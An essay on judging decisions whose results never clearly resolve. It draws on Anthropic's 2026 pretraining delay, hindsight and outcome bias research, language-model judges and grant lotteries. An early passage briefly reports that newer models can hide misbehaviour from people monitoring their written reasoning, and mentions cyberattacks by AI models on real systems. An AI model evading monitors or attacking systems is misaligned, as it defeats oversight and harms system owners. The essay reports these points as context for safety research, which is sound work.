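# Judging research directions and strategic choices that never clearly resolve

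## Why some choices never get a clear result

Funders, research leaders and governments often make choices that nobody can later judge with confidence. A foundation backs one line of research over another, or a company postpones a product to make it safer. Years later, the results may be good or bad, but many other events may have contributed to them, and nobody knows what the rejected option would have led to. This is an old problem in science policy, and psychologists, economists and funders have each worked on parts of it. Two decisions that the AI company Anthropic announced within a week of each other in late 2026 illustrate most of the difficulty.

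### Two decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. Its main aim used to be to explain a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Another is the need to investigate the causes of a run of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on real systems.

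Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had announced a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to steer safely, and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. One was to postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wrote, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months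 apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, got a much smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thought was slightly too low. The company's other research continues while pretraining waits, which helps explain why a six-week delay has such a small effect. The two estimates don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei compared the delay with the gap between rival companies, while Lifland measured its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Neither number measures improvements in security and alignment, which were the delay's stated purpose.

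### Confounded, late and counterfactual results

Suppose that by the end of 2028 nobody has stolen an Anthropic model and the company's models behave well. It would be hard to say how much credit the delay deserves because of confounding, which means that other causes are mixed in with the choice and a difference in results can't be credited to the choice alone. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. Amodei had also committed the company, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimated that this wait, if it applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A good record in 2028 would reflect all these measures, as well as what rivals, regulators and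 thieves did in the meantime.

Results also come late. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) gives the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that biologists with a grant from the US National Science Foundation found in Yellowstone National Park and described in 1969. A reviewer in 1979 would have written the grant off as wasteful. In the 1980s, Kary Mullis and the Cetus Corporation used the bacterium's unusual properties to develop the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way of copying DNA. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months is a short wait by comparison, but judging his team's change of direction fairly also requires the results of the old agenda, which was designed to be long-term.

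The remaining obstacle is that we can't observe the counterfactual, what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen otherwise, and waiting doesn't change that. Another commenter on the delay asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the announced delay changed very little. Lifland's 2 to 3 days is also an estimate of a counterfactual, and nobody will be able to check it directly because only one version of 2027 will happen.

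*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a similar turn at Google DeepMind a year earlier, so Anthropic's interpretability team has fewer teams still using the old approach to compare itself with. Some researchers are still optimistic about that approach. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues from work at the company Goodfire that people can understand most neurons in even very large models, and that researchers had misread the evidence that models were hopelessly tangled. If Cammarata is right, the old aim was more attainable than many believed, but Anthropic's team still might not have achieved it, or not soon enough to help with the models now in use.

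Azoulay and Li write that for many years the US National Institutes of Health spent its Alzheimer's money mainly on the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease. When another hypothesis has received little funding and produced few results, it is hard to tell whether the idea is bad or the funding was too small.

Strategic choices still rest on counterfactual claims. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, says its grant decisions rely on judgments about what will happen if it makes a grant and what will happen if it does not. Amodei makes a larger claim about Anthropic, which was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. He writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy" and cites occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue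 or part of its commercial lead. Those occasions are good evidence that the company will make sacrifices for its aims, but weak evidence about what would have happened without it, particularly as Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

An election forecast has none of these problems. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70 percent chance learns the result from an official count within days or weeks of a known date. Scoring the forecast doesn't require knowing why the candidate won or what would have happened under a different forecast. One election still says little about the forecaster's skill, because events with a 30 percent chance happen often. After several hundred forecasts, though, anyone can check whether the events given a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. Parts of Anthropic's decisions resolve in this way, such as whether pretraining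 starts in January, but no known date or official count will settle whether the delay made anyone safer.

### Decision quality

When results are this hard to read, one alternative is to judge decision quality, meaning how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, whatever happened afterwards. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. The first will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. The expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 500 deaths prevented for both. For a funder who cares only about expected value, the two choices are equally good, even though the second will probably achieve nothing.

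A board that judged its staff by results would punish that funder for a sound choice, and people tend to judge this way. Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision by its result even when we learn nothing from the result about the reasoning. Hindsight bias makes the result look more predictable than it was.

For choices like Anthropic's, judging the reasoning has the advantage that some premises can be checked now. Lindsey's case rests partly on the claim that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing, and researchers can test that claim without waiting to see how the team's new work turns out. The weak point is that somebody has to estimate the probabilities, such as the 10 percent in the grant example. If the true chance was 1 percent, the risky grant was worth 50 lives rather than 500, and nobody could tell from a single failure which figure was right. Coefficient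 Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. A funder who writes persuasive cases could score well on reasoning for decades while backing projects that have almost no chance of success.

So the judgment still has to take results into account at some point. A single result is mostly luck, but a funder who chooses better should get better results over many choices. How many choices it takes for the difference to show depends on how the value is spread among them.

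### Why a few hits carry most of the value

Returns on research are very uneven. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the top 10 percent captured between 48 and 93 percent of the returns. A hit here means a rare project worth many times as much as the typical one.

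Part of the explanation is that ideas can be reused at little extra cost. Once somebody has published a method of copying DNA, thousands of laboratories can build on it, whereas a result that interests only six specialists won't spread beyond them. Inventors also have different aims. In *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin model firms that choose between incremental inventions, with small gains and little uncertainty, and novel ones, which cost more and may return a great deal or nothing.

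Some funders have built a strategy on this pattern. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said that if the expected value was high enough, it was open to supporting work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure. Its examples of past successes included the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the early studies that led to the contraceptive pill. It acknowledged a possible survivorship bias, since people remember the philanthropists whose long shots succeeded but have no similar list of those whose long shots failed.

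Azoulay and Li show that funding a large portfolio of projects can make sense even when each project looks absurd on its own. Suppose a society funds 200,000 projects at $1 million each, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a cure for cancer. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99999^200,000, or about 14 percent, which leaves an 86 percent chance of at least one cure. (Their chapter prints the odds as 0.00001 percent per project, which would give only about 2 percent overall, but their published answer of 87 percent fits odds of roughly 1 in 100,000.) This calculation holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Even then, the society would have followed a sensible plan and still have about a one in seven chance of spending $200 billion without finding a cure.

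Scherer and Harhoff are less hopeful that holding many projects will even out the results. They found that returns are so lopsided that even large portfolios still vary substantially. When one project can outweigh a thousand others, the total depends on whether the portfolio includes that project, and adding more ordinary projects does not remove the uncertainty.

### How many grants it takes to tell two funders apart

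Suppose one funder has a true hit rate of 2 percent and another has a true hit rate of 1 percent, which is a large difference in skill. Each makes 20 grants a year. After five years and 100 grants each, the better funder has only about a 61 percent chance of being ahead on hits. They tie about 21 percent of the time, and the worse funder leads about 18 percent of the time. The better funder also has a 13 percent chance of having had no hits at all.

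Statisticians plan a comparison like this by fixing two error rates. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm: at 5 percent, two equally good funders would appear to differ, through luck alone, in one comparison out of twenty. Power is the chance of noticing a difference that really exists, and at 80 percent the comparison would still miss a real difference one time in five. With those conventional values, the standard approximate formula for the number of grants *n* that each funder must make is:

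n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The square bracket measures how much the hit counts scatter by chance. For rates of 2 and 1 percent, it is 0.0196 + 0.0099, or 0.0295. The gap between the rates is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.0295 and dividing by 0.0001 gives about 2,300 grants for each funder, which would take about 115 years at 20 grants a year.

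The comparison needs so many grants mainly because hits are rare. If the rates were 20 and 10 percent, still a factor of two, the same formula would give about 200 grants each, or ten years' work. Much of the appeal of proxies, early measures such as citations that stand in for the long-run result, is that they are far more common than hits. The rarity of hits also helps explain why funders treat some grants differently from others. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, favoured clear expectations and regular progress checks for charities with well-evidenced, quantifiable work, but thought the approach unsuitable for high-risk goals with very long horizons.

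The figure of 2,300 is optimistic because it depends on everyone agreeing which grants were hits, all the hits being apparent by the time of the count, and every hit being worth the same. Coefficient Giving's funding of gene drives against malaria, a technique for spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. Anyone counting hits would have to decide whether to record it as a miss or leave it unscored. Both funders would also change over a century, with new staff, new fields and new money arriving every few years.

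A confidence interval shows the same uncertainty for a single record. If a funder has 2 hits in 100 grants, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Roughly, these are the rates compatible with the record. More exactly, if many funders calculated intervals the same way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the funder's true rate. This funder could therefore be very poor or superb.

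### Selection and randomisation

More grants reduce the role of luck but don't correct unfair comparisons. Funders give money to the most promising applicants, who would probably have done better than the rest even without the money. This is called selection, where whatever sorts people into groups also affects how well they do later. A famous funder may have more hits simply because stronger scientists apply there, and studying 2,300 grants, or 23,000, would only measure that advantage more precisely.

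Randomisation deals with selection by awarding grants by lottery. In a large enough pool, the winners and losers are then alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure. A later gap between them comes from the grant or from luck, and the significance level is how often luck alone would produce a false alarm. Azoulay and Li urge funders to compare the scientists they support with a control group, and to consider randomised experiments on their own funding practices. But randomisation does not make results arrive sooner or hits more common. It also needs many similar cases, which a science agency has in its thousands of applicants but Anthropic lacked when it had only one next model to delay.

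## Experiments on how people judge a decision once they know the result

Unlike funders, psychologists can randomise the result. They describe the same event or decision to all readers, give different readers different endings, and compare their judgments.

### Fischhoff's altered endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) used this method to measure hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know well. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two came from a therapist's case histories. Each event had four possible endings. One group read no ending, while four other groups each read a different ending presented as true, so three of those four groups had false information. Everyone then estimated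 how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who read that the British had won gave the fact that British officers learned caution only after defeats a relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

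Raising a probability estimate after learning the result can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back. After two reds and two blues, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50 percent. If that ball is blue, the estimate should go up (to about 57 percent, for someone who began by treating every mix as equally likely). Similarly, a student could reasonably infer from a Gurkha victory that the Gurkhas had been stronger than they had seemed from the passage.

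Fischhoff's next two experiments ruled out this defence. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were 9.2 points above those of students who hadn't known it. He then asked 94 others to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had read no ending, and those who knew an ending overshot by 8.7 points. A reviewer does something similar when asking what a funder could have known ten years ago. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

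Later researchers have mostly found the bias, but its size varies widely. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. This is equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.35, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT counts a second failure, by Pinto (2024), but its title and wording are so close to Seda's that it may not be an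 independent test.

The bias also affects judgments about research findings. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication, with 608 people and a *d* of 0.40, of a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people react to the results of experiments. A reviewer should therefore expect some hindsight bias, though these studies can't predict how large it will be in a particular panel.

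### The same decision with a good or bad result

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely a result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people would judge a decision by its result even when they knew the exact odds. In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

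Across the matched cases, a successful result raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced apart, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs and the failed one higher in 9 percent. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

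One explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, 41 students also rated how important each argument was. Their ratings shifted with the result when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided, so attention explains at most part of the effect.

Students might also have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey's third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have further information. Forty students rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. His rating was 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. Even if he declined the gamble, its result affected his rating. When he took the $200, he was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This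 matters for research strategy because people sometimes learn how a rejected option turned out, for instance when a rival laboratory pursues it.

The fourth experiment found the same bias in predictions about the person who made the decision. The students knew that the physician who chose the operation would not perform it, and they rated his competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were 3.4 points higher when the result was good, even after Baron and Hershey excluded students who thought the result was relevant to competence.

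The last experiment is the most telling, because the students who judged by results preferred the worse decider. The participants were 111 students in a decision-making course that Baron taught. Each imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that was evidence that the unknown deck was mostly red, and it was right if the first card was black. But when the pair won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the other student choose again and 1 became less willing. When the pair lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

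Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate of the effect in the surgery case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people after registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each person saw only one ending, as most reviewers do. Participants rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision, the *d* was 0.77. The original effects were 0.53 and 0.21, but comparing the two studies is risky because the students in 1988 had seen both endings.

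Only 44 of Aiyer's participants said the result should not count, and they still showed the bias (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought it should count. This differs from what Baron and Hershey's students said, and it suggests that many people judge decisions by their results on principle, some perhaps because they think a good decision is one that works.

Aiyer and colleagues also found that people held the decider more responsible after a success (an average of 6.0 out of 7) than after a failure (5.5), the opposite of what they had expected. People held patients more responsible than physicians, at 5.9 against 5.6. Responsibility did not explain the outcome bias. In an exploratory analysis, the belief that most people would have made the same choice seemed to explain about 15 percent of the bias, and no other factor seemed to explain any. Every group read an ending, so the experiment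 can't separate credit for success from blame for failure.

The mistake is easier to see in a larger survey, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of answers from more than 2,000 people. On average, participants rated the decision 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The printed questionnaire gives an 8 percent death rate for the successful operation and a 2 percent rate for the fatal one. If participants saw those figures, they gave the lower rating to the safer decision.

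### When a result is fair evidence

These experiments give the judge everything the decider knew. Baron and Hershey accepted that the result can be useful to a judge when the decider knew more. For example, a physician has examined the patient, but a reviewer has only the file. If the patient dies, the reviewer can reasonably suspect that the physician overlooked a warning sign. They added that results are especially useful when deciders have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew. A board reading its own staff's account of a grant is often in that position.

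Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the fair adjustment. Suppose that good funders succeed with 12 percent of their grants and poor ones with 8 percent, and that the two kinds are equally common. A board knows nothing about a new funder except that the first grant succeeded. The chance that this funder is good is then:

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60 percent

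After a failure, the calculation is 0.44 ÷ 0.90, or about 49 percent. One failed grant should therefore hardly change the board's opinion, while one success should improve it enough that it would take about nine failures to cancel the effect.

A rare result is stronger evidence than a common one, and in surgery the rare result is the bad one. If 6 percent of good physicians' patients die and 10 percent of poor ones' do, a death lowers the chance that the physician is good from 50 to 37.5 percent, while a survival raises it only to 51 percent. The same applies to precautions. If thefts of AI models are rare whatever a company does, a year without one is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to delay training, though a theft would be stronger evidence.

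When the judge knows everything relevant, as in the roulette cases, good and poor deciders who made the same choice had the same chance of success. The judge therefore learns nothing about the decider from the result, and changing the rating because of it is an error. With less information, some change is justified, but the board needs the 12 and 8 percent figures to work out how much, and hits are so rare that it usually doesn't know them.

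Hindsight bias can distort those figures as well. If a grant fails, the board might decide that the warning signs were obvious, and that a good funder would have chosen a grant with a 50 percent chance of success instead of the 12 percent. The failure would then lower the board's estimate of the chance that the funder is good to 35 percent instead of 49. The board would be applying Bayes' rule correctly, but to a number it had inflated because it knew the grant had failed.

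### Basketball coaches after a narrow defeat

To show that people outside the laboratory overreact to results, researchers need a setting, such as professional basketball, where they can measure how informative a result is. Lefgren, Platt and Price's *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015) studied when coaches in the NBA, the main American league, changed their strategy. Teams that lose by one point have played about as well as teams that win by one. As Price explained in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, the two groups also win almost the same share of their five games before and after.

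In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The chance of a change falls steeply between a one-point loss and a one-point win, which is hard to explain if coaches are responding to how well the team played rather than to whether it won.

Price and his colleagues also looked at free throws, the unopposed shots a player takes after a foul. A coach has almost no control over how accurately the other team shoots them. Yet when opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but the other team's luck is no reason to change the line-up at all. BYU News, published by the three economists' university, reported their estimate that hasty changes caused about one extra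 loss per team each season.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League, though in some cases it had weakened over time. These coaches are experienced professionals with a strong interest in winning, and they get a clear result after every game, which is far better feedback than research funders receive. Still, changing a line-up is different from rating a past decision. A coach who expects the owner to judge by the score might change the team to be seen doing something, in which case the outcome bias would be partly the owner's.

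### What reduces the biases

Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help. In Fischhoff's second experiment, telling people to ignore the ending reduced its effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concluded that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggested that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might work.

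There is slightly more evidence on how to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and others (2016) in which people relied less on results if the researchers first drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions. How cases are presented to reviewers may matter too. Baron and Hershey's students, who saw each case with both outcomes, gave identical ratings in 46 percent of pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. They may only have wanted to look consistent, but even that would be useful in a review. A foundation could ask its reviewers to rate the original case for a grant before they learn the result, or mix in similar grants that ended differently.

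If a forecast is written down when a decision is made, reviewers don't have to reconstruct what somebody believed. In the experiment on Nixon's visits, people misremembered their own forecasts, which a written probability would have preserved. Lifland's published estimate of what Anthropic's delay would achieve is one such record. Organisations that write reviews only after a project has ended often lack one. Even with a written forecast, knowing the result can still sway reviewers when they judge whether the belief was reasonable.

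### Language models as judges

Language models learned from human writing and now grade a lot of work, including their own, so researchers have begun to look for the same biases in them. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether bad luck affects what a model does next. Many AI agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent.

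In the main test, a scripted run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the latest result before choosing a tool. Adding one more failure to the log was never enough to make the better tool look worse than the other. Across 11 models, the new session still chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

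Some of this could be fair inference. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent accidents, and 18 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have suspected that the tool had developed a fault. The lesson contained no new evidence in either case. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no such effect. Six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect, which reached 35 points in the worst case. For the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect as large as 10 points.

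Instructions helped the models more than they had helped Fischhoff's students. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, the rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1 percent. Asking for a lesson after every failure, as human managers also commonly do, may therefore be part of the problem.

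Nakayashiki measured the models' choices, not their ratings of anyone's decisions. He cites work closer to this question by Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models and found much larger effects than in people. He also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete medical timeline. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests seven language models and eight more specialised systems as judges. It uses a list of known biases that includes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge may overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct. This resembles outcome bias, although a correct answer to a logic problem is usually better evidence of sound reasoning than a successful grant is.

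Testing models for hindsight is difficult because they may already know the result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often contain both a piece of news and later articles about how markets reacted, so a model can learn an event and its outcome together. A model judging a grant might therefore know the result even if it had been removed from the file. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that his students wouldn't know how they had ended. Researchers testing a model trained on much of the internet may need invented cases like Nakayashiki's, or decisions whose results arrived after the model's training data ended.

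## Grants awarded partly by lottery

Some funders now award grants by partial lottery, in which reviewers screen the proposals and a random draw decides among some or all of those that pass. Most funders adopted lotteries to make their decisions fairer or to ease the burden on their panels, not to study the effects of grants. A draw can still serve as an experiment if someone tracks the unsuccessful applicants as well as the winners. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues warn in *Research funder's handbook* that trying something new is not an experiment unless the funder has planned how to learn from it.

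### How a draw works

In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to use a lottery. Its Explorer Grants provide NZ$150,000, about US$100,000, for up to two years of health research that might transform a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants send a short, anonymous proposal. Three panel members consider whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and each votes yes or no. A proposal with at least two yes votes enters the lottery. Staff then use a spreadsheet to assign each of these proposals a random number, and fund them in ascending order until the budget runs out.

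The draw is unrelated to applicants' talent or ambition, so comparing its winners with its losers avoids the selection problem that spoils most comparisons of funded and unfunded researchers. The comparison is valid only for applicants who entered the draw, because those the panel rejected never had a chance of winning.

The comparison also needs proposals that lost the draw. Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications, and 86 of them passed the panel. Of those, 56 were funded and 30 lost the draw, with 14 of the losses in the first year. In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered every proposal that passed, so no draw was needed. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports that in a smaller trial at the University of Leeds, six of 26 eligible applications entered the draw and one won.

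### Whether the money helped

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024), used the New Zealand draw to measure how a grant affects a researcher's output. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published about 5 percent less than losers (a rate ratio of 0.95) and were cited about 6 percent more (1.06). The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true ratio if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.67 to 1.39 for publications and from 0.79 to 1.43 for citations.

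Intervals this wide make it unlikely that the grant raised either measure by half or more, but they don't rule out effects that would matter to a funder. The data are consistent with a 30 percent increase in publications or a 30 percent decrease, which could happen if the winners spent two years on a difficult idea. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, his research centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but that the study was an important proof of concept. If publications vary as much elsewhere as they did in New Zealand, a trial would need about 2,600 researchers, 30 times as many as this one, to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent gain.

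The ratio compares winning this grant with whatever the losers did instead. The council let them apply again the next year, and some may have found money elsewhere. Even a precise ratio close to 1 could therefore mean either that the grant was useless or that good researchers who lose one grant usually find another. Publications are also a poor measure of a scheme that aims at transformative research, because if 1 or 2 percent of projects are hits, a group of 88 would contain only one or two.

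### Who applies and who wins

A lottery might also change who applies and who wins. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced one for its Small Research Grants in 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw selects the winners from the roughly 60 percent that do. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70 percent, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. The share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent of applications and from 11 to 17 percent of awards. The share from Black or Black British researchers rose from 3 to 4 percent of applications and from 2 to 3 percent of awards.

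Applications might have risen without the lottery, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?*, compared the Small Research Grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the fellowship schemes from the change in the grants. This assumes that the grants and fellowships would have followed the same trend without the switch. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

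The lottery, or the publicity around it, probably changed who applied, but the evidence that it changed applicants' odds is weaker. The Asian share of awards was two percentage points below the Asian share of applications both before and after the switch. Most of the extra diversity among winners therefore seems to come from the larger and more varied group of applicants. Although a draw treats everyone in the pool equally, it can't correct a bias in the threshold for entering the pool.

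The academy hasn't yet reported what its winners achieved. The grants last up to two years, and it extended the trial to 2028 partly to allow time for results. *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (虎嗅网, August 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, gives the same applicant figures. This trial should eventually be far more informative than New Zealand's. With 1,100 applications and a 60 percent pass rate, about 660 enter the draw in a round. Four such rounds would total roughly 2,600, including some repeat applications.

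Lotteries have saved applicants less work than some of their advocates hoped. In New Zealand, 75 percent of the applicants who answered a survey by Liu and colleagues said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their proposal. They still had to persuade a panel before the draw. A foundation in Hamburg that supports innovation in universities holds the draw first, and only the winners may submit a full application. According to 虎嗅网, this cut the estimated cost of reviewing by about 68 percent, and women's share of grant winners rose from 38 to about 47 percent.

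### Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

The Austrian Science Fund set up its 1000 Ideas programme for research too speculative for its ordinary grants. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) covers five rounds in which the fund made 107 grants from 1,135 applications. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury then discusses the most promising ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and labels others worthy of funding. The board then picks a similar number of winners from the second group by lottery, using sealed letters. Winners are not told whether they were chosen by the jury or by lottery.

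The jury doesn't seem to have avoided risk. In a survey, 57 percent of the applicants it picked outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure. The figure was 46 percent for those who entered the draw and 40 percent for those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

A fair draw can't favour any kind of research or applicant, so the results don't support Vingre and colleagues' further conclusion that the lottery directs money towards more novel research. Among applicants in the draw, those whose earlier publications combined fields in more unusual ways had a higher chance of funding, by 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation (the typical spread between applicants). The same increase in past citations went with a chance almost 16 points lower. These links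 must come from luck in a small pool or from something in the statistical model, such as mixing years in which the odds of winning differed. A lottery can stop a jury's tastes from affecting the final choice, and over many draws the links should then be close to zero. The pattern also matters for later comparisons, because the winners had more interdisciplinary records than the losers before they received any money.

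The evaluators compared all the funded applicants with all the unfunded ones, including those the jury had turned down. This comparison loses the main advantage of a lottery, random assignment, and depends instead on both groups having been on the same trend beforehand. After the award, funded researchers' work became slightly more interdisciplinary, by about 5 percent of the average score. The estimated effect on average citations was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

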